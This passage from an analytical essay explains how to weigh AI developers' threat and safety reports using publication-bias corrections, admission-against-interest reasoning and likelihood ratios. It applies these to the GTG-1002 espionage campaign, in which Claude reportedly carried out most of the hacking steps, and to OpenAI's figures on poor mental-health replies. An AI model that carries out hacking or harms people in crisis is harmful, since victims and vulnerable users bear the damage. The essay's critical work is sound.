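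The second method needs many estimates of varying precision. Without selection, the imprecise studies should show the same pattern of results as the precise ones, but with more scatter. If weak results are missing from the imprecise studies, the size of the gap shows how strong the selection was. This method assumes that precise and imprecise studies measured similar effects.

Andrews and Kasy applied the first method to 18 economics experiments and estimated that statistically significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as other results. Sixteen of the 18 originally seemed to rule out zero effect, but only six did after correcting for this bias. Among 73 psychology results, the number fell from 62 to 28. They applied the second method to about a thousand estimates from 37 studies of American minimum wages, and the correction roughly halved the estimated average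 harm to employment.

Threat reports can't support a correction like this. Their cases, such as a fake dating network and a stolen drone design, don't estimate the same quantity, have no margins of error, and can't be repeated. Even with 18 comparable experiments, the uncertainty in Andrews and Kasy's estimate of selection was almost as large as the estimate. A selection model also gives only relative chances of publication, so readers couldn't use it to work out how many cases a developer had withheld.

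The more basic problem is that the model works by reweighting unfavourable results, so if a developer publishes only successful disruptions, there is nothing to count ten times. Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, proposes a simpler check with the same limitation, which is to drop every favourable study and average the rest. If the average still shows a benefit, a preference for favourable studies could not have created it, however strong that preference was.

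One of her examples is a set of 99 trials of a gentler needle for spinal taps. Together, the trials suggested that it halved the risk of headache. The 68 without a clearly favourable result still suggested a 29% reduction, so the benefit looks real. When the same check was applied to a group of cancer drugs, an apparent 18% reduction in the risk of death or worsening disease disappeared. But the check can't be done if every published study is favourable.

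Safety results are better suited to correction, because many are scores on standard tests that outsiders could repeat, but so far there are few repeats.

### Cases, admissions and second sources

Even without a statistical correction, a reader can treat different kinds of claim differently. One true case proves that something can happen, but not how often it does. Eight published cases could come from a total of eight operations or 8,000, and Anthropic warns that its cases aren't typical. A single case can also disprove a claim that something never happens. Anthropic found that its biological filters weren't running on its contractor platforms, which refutes any assumption that they ran everywhere.

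Admissions deserve more trust than boasts, and American courts have a rule based on the same idea. They normally exclude statements made outside court by people who can't be questioned. Under the federal rule of evidence reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, the courts can make an exception if a statement was so damaging to the speaker's financial or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

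Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer admits a given kind of failure in 20% of the cases where it happened and in 1% of the cases where it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 20, which makes the admission much stronger evidence than the favourable test result, with its ratio of 3. A company's admissions can therefore be good evidence even if it isn't especially candid, as long as it is unlikely to make up failures.

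A developer's admission against its own interest doesn't make its other claims more credible. The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Williamson v. United States* (1994, reproduced by FindLaw). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who confessed to transporting it but said it belonged to Williamson, then refused to testify at Williamson's trial. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". The court held that a judge must examine each statement separately, and that Harris's confession did not make his accusation more credible.

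Four of the nine justices would have gone further and excluded everything Harris said. He had been caught with the drugs, so admitting that he carried them did him little further harm, and blaming someone else might have got him a shorter sentence. The same doubt applies to a developer that admits a failure after a journalist or a security company has already exposed it.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admits that its systems sometimes did not behave as intended in sensitive situations, and that it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. It also says that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The admission is good evidence that the failures happened, but it does not make the 25% figure more credible.

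A second source helps only to the extent that it could have reached a different answer. If a reader starts at 50% and each source has a likelihood ratio of 3, one source raises belief to 75%, two independent sources raise it to 90%, and three raise it to 96%. If the later sources only repeat the first, belief should stay at 75%. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, for example, includes some results from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. Guru and colleagues disclose this, but someone who saw the same figures in both reports could easily count them twice.

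### Four claims

The table applies these rules to four published claims. The percentages are rough judgements, because nobody has the publication rates needed to calculate them.

| Published claim | What a reader can accept | Confidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GTG-1002 espionage campaign occurred | Someone used Claude in a real hacking campaign against several organisations | Very high, over 95% | Who was behind it, and how much they stole |
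| Claude did 80 to 90% of the work | Claude carried out most of the technical steps | Fairly high, about 85% | The percentage |
| Riskier accounts rose from 33.5% to 56.1% | The share rose among the accounts Anthropic studied | Almost certain | |
| | Misuse of Claude became more dangerous | Modest, about 65% | By how much |
| Poor mental-health replies fell by 65 to 80% | The update reduced poor replies | High, about 90% | The size of the reduction |

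Outsiders can check very little about the GTG-1002 campaign, but inventing it would have been reckless. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and affected organisations, so many people outside the company could have exposed a fabrication. If a company that found such a campaign would publish it half the time, and a company that found nothing would make one up 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 50, and a reader who started at 50% belief should move to 98% on seeing the report. These figures are hypothetical, but the 1% would have to be far higher to make the campaign doubtful.

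This reasoning supports only the claim that the campaign existed. Anthropic could have been honestly mistaken about who was responsible, and there might have been nobody able to correct it. Guru and colleagues later reported that the group used 30 hacking techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, but both figures come from Anthropic, so they add no independent support.

The claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work is weaker because Anthropic never explained what it counted. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes another version, from the company's blog post, in which AI performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign". A share of the whole campaign ought to count the work people did beforehand to build the framework.

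Counting the time people spent building the framework could greatly change Claude's share of the total. If Claude worked for four hours on each of 30 targets and people worked for ten minutes on each, Claude's share of the time would be 96%. Adding a hypothetical 200 hours for people to build the framework would reduce it to 37%. A reader can accept that Claude did most of the hands-on hacking, which fits the speed of the requests, without accepting any particular percentage.

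There is little reason to doubt Anthropic's figures for the rise in risky accounts. Guru and colleagues also checked whether one part of their score, the user's technical skill, accounted for the results. Removing it left the ranking of the 832 accounts almost unchanged. But this check does not cover accounts outside the study.

If Anthropic included 416 banned accounts from each half of the year and left out just as many, the share of riskier accounts among all banned accounts could have been anywhere from 17 to 67% in the first half and 28 to 78% in the second. These ranges overlap, so the share could have fallen. A fall would require an extreme pattern of omissions, though, so a rise is still the better guess.

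Better detection is a more plausible explanation for the rise than extreme omissions. If such a rise had a 90% chance of appearing when misuse became more dangerous and a 50% chance when only detection improved, the likelihood ratio would be 1.8, and a reader's belief that misuse had become more dangerous would go from 50% to 64%. A repeat of the study would be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has since updated its detection systems to look for the techniques that go with high risk scores. It should expect to find a larger share of risky accounts next time even if misuse stays the same.

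OpenAI's mental-health figures are better supported than the 80 to 90% figure because three methods all found an improvement. OpenAI ran or organised all three, so they are only partly independent. It also left its most flattering numbers, reductions of up to 94% in an automated test, out of the headline.

The size of the improvement is much less certain, and OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile. If GPT-5 originally gave 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o, and the October update removed 65% of the remainder, the updated model should have given about 74% fewer than GPT-4o (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). The clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems found 39% fewer. They were grading deliberately difficult conversations, so the figures may all be correct for what they measured, but they don't give a single estimate of how much safer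 ChatGPT became.

The 65% estimate for ordinary use could also partly describe replies to people who weren't in crisis. OpenAI says that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that finding such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. At that rate, even a good detector could produce mostly false alarms. Among a million messages, about 100 would be real cases. A detector that caught 80 of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other messages would flag about 1,080 messages, and only about 7% of them would be real cases. OpenAI doesn't give its detector's error rates in the announcement, so readers can't tell how much false alarms affect the 65%.

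### Discounting too much

Missing proof is strong evidence against a claim only if a true claim would probably have come with proof. Suppose developers withhold victims' names in 90% of real hacking cases and in every invented one. A report without names should then lower a reader's belief only from 50% to 47%. A missing explanation for a percentage matters more, because explaining one rarely endangers anyone. If 60% of well-founded percentages came with an explanation and only 10% of careless ones did, a missing explanation should lower belief from 50% to 31%. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate why readers should worry more that Anthropic doesn't explain its method than that it doesn't name victims.

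Even a seriously exaggerated claim can be partly true. All 12 older antidepressants still beat a placebo after researchers restored the missing trials. Under Mathur's check, the worst-case average still pointed in the original direction in 66% of a sample of published reviews from several fields, and in 25% it was also clearly different from zero. A reader who dismissed every result that selective reporting might have inflated would have rejected those findings too.

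A claim can be worth acting on even if it is unlikely to be true. If a developer describes a new way of breaking into hotel networks, a hotel chain might give the warning only a 20% chance of applying to its own systems. If checking costs $2,000 and a missed break-in would cost $500,000, the expected loss from ignoring the warning is $100,000, so the chain should check. A government deciding whether to ban a product based on the same report should want much better evidence, because acting on a false claim would do far more harm.

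Discounting every company's claims equally also removes the reward for providing better evidence. If readers had the same 75% confidence in a developer's audited result as in a competitor's press release, the developer would have paid for the audit and gained nothing. Under the invented figures at the start, a developer with a working safeguard can raise a reader's confidence from 75% to 95% by committing to publish the result whether or not it is favorable.
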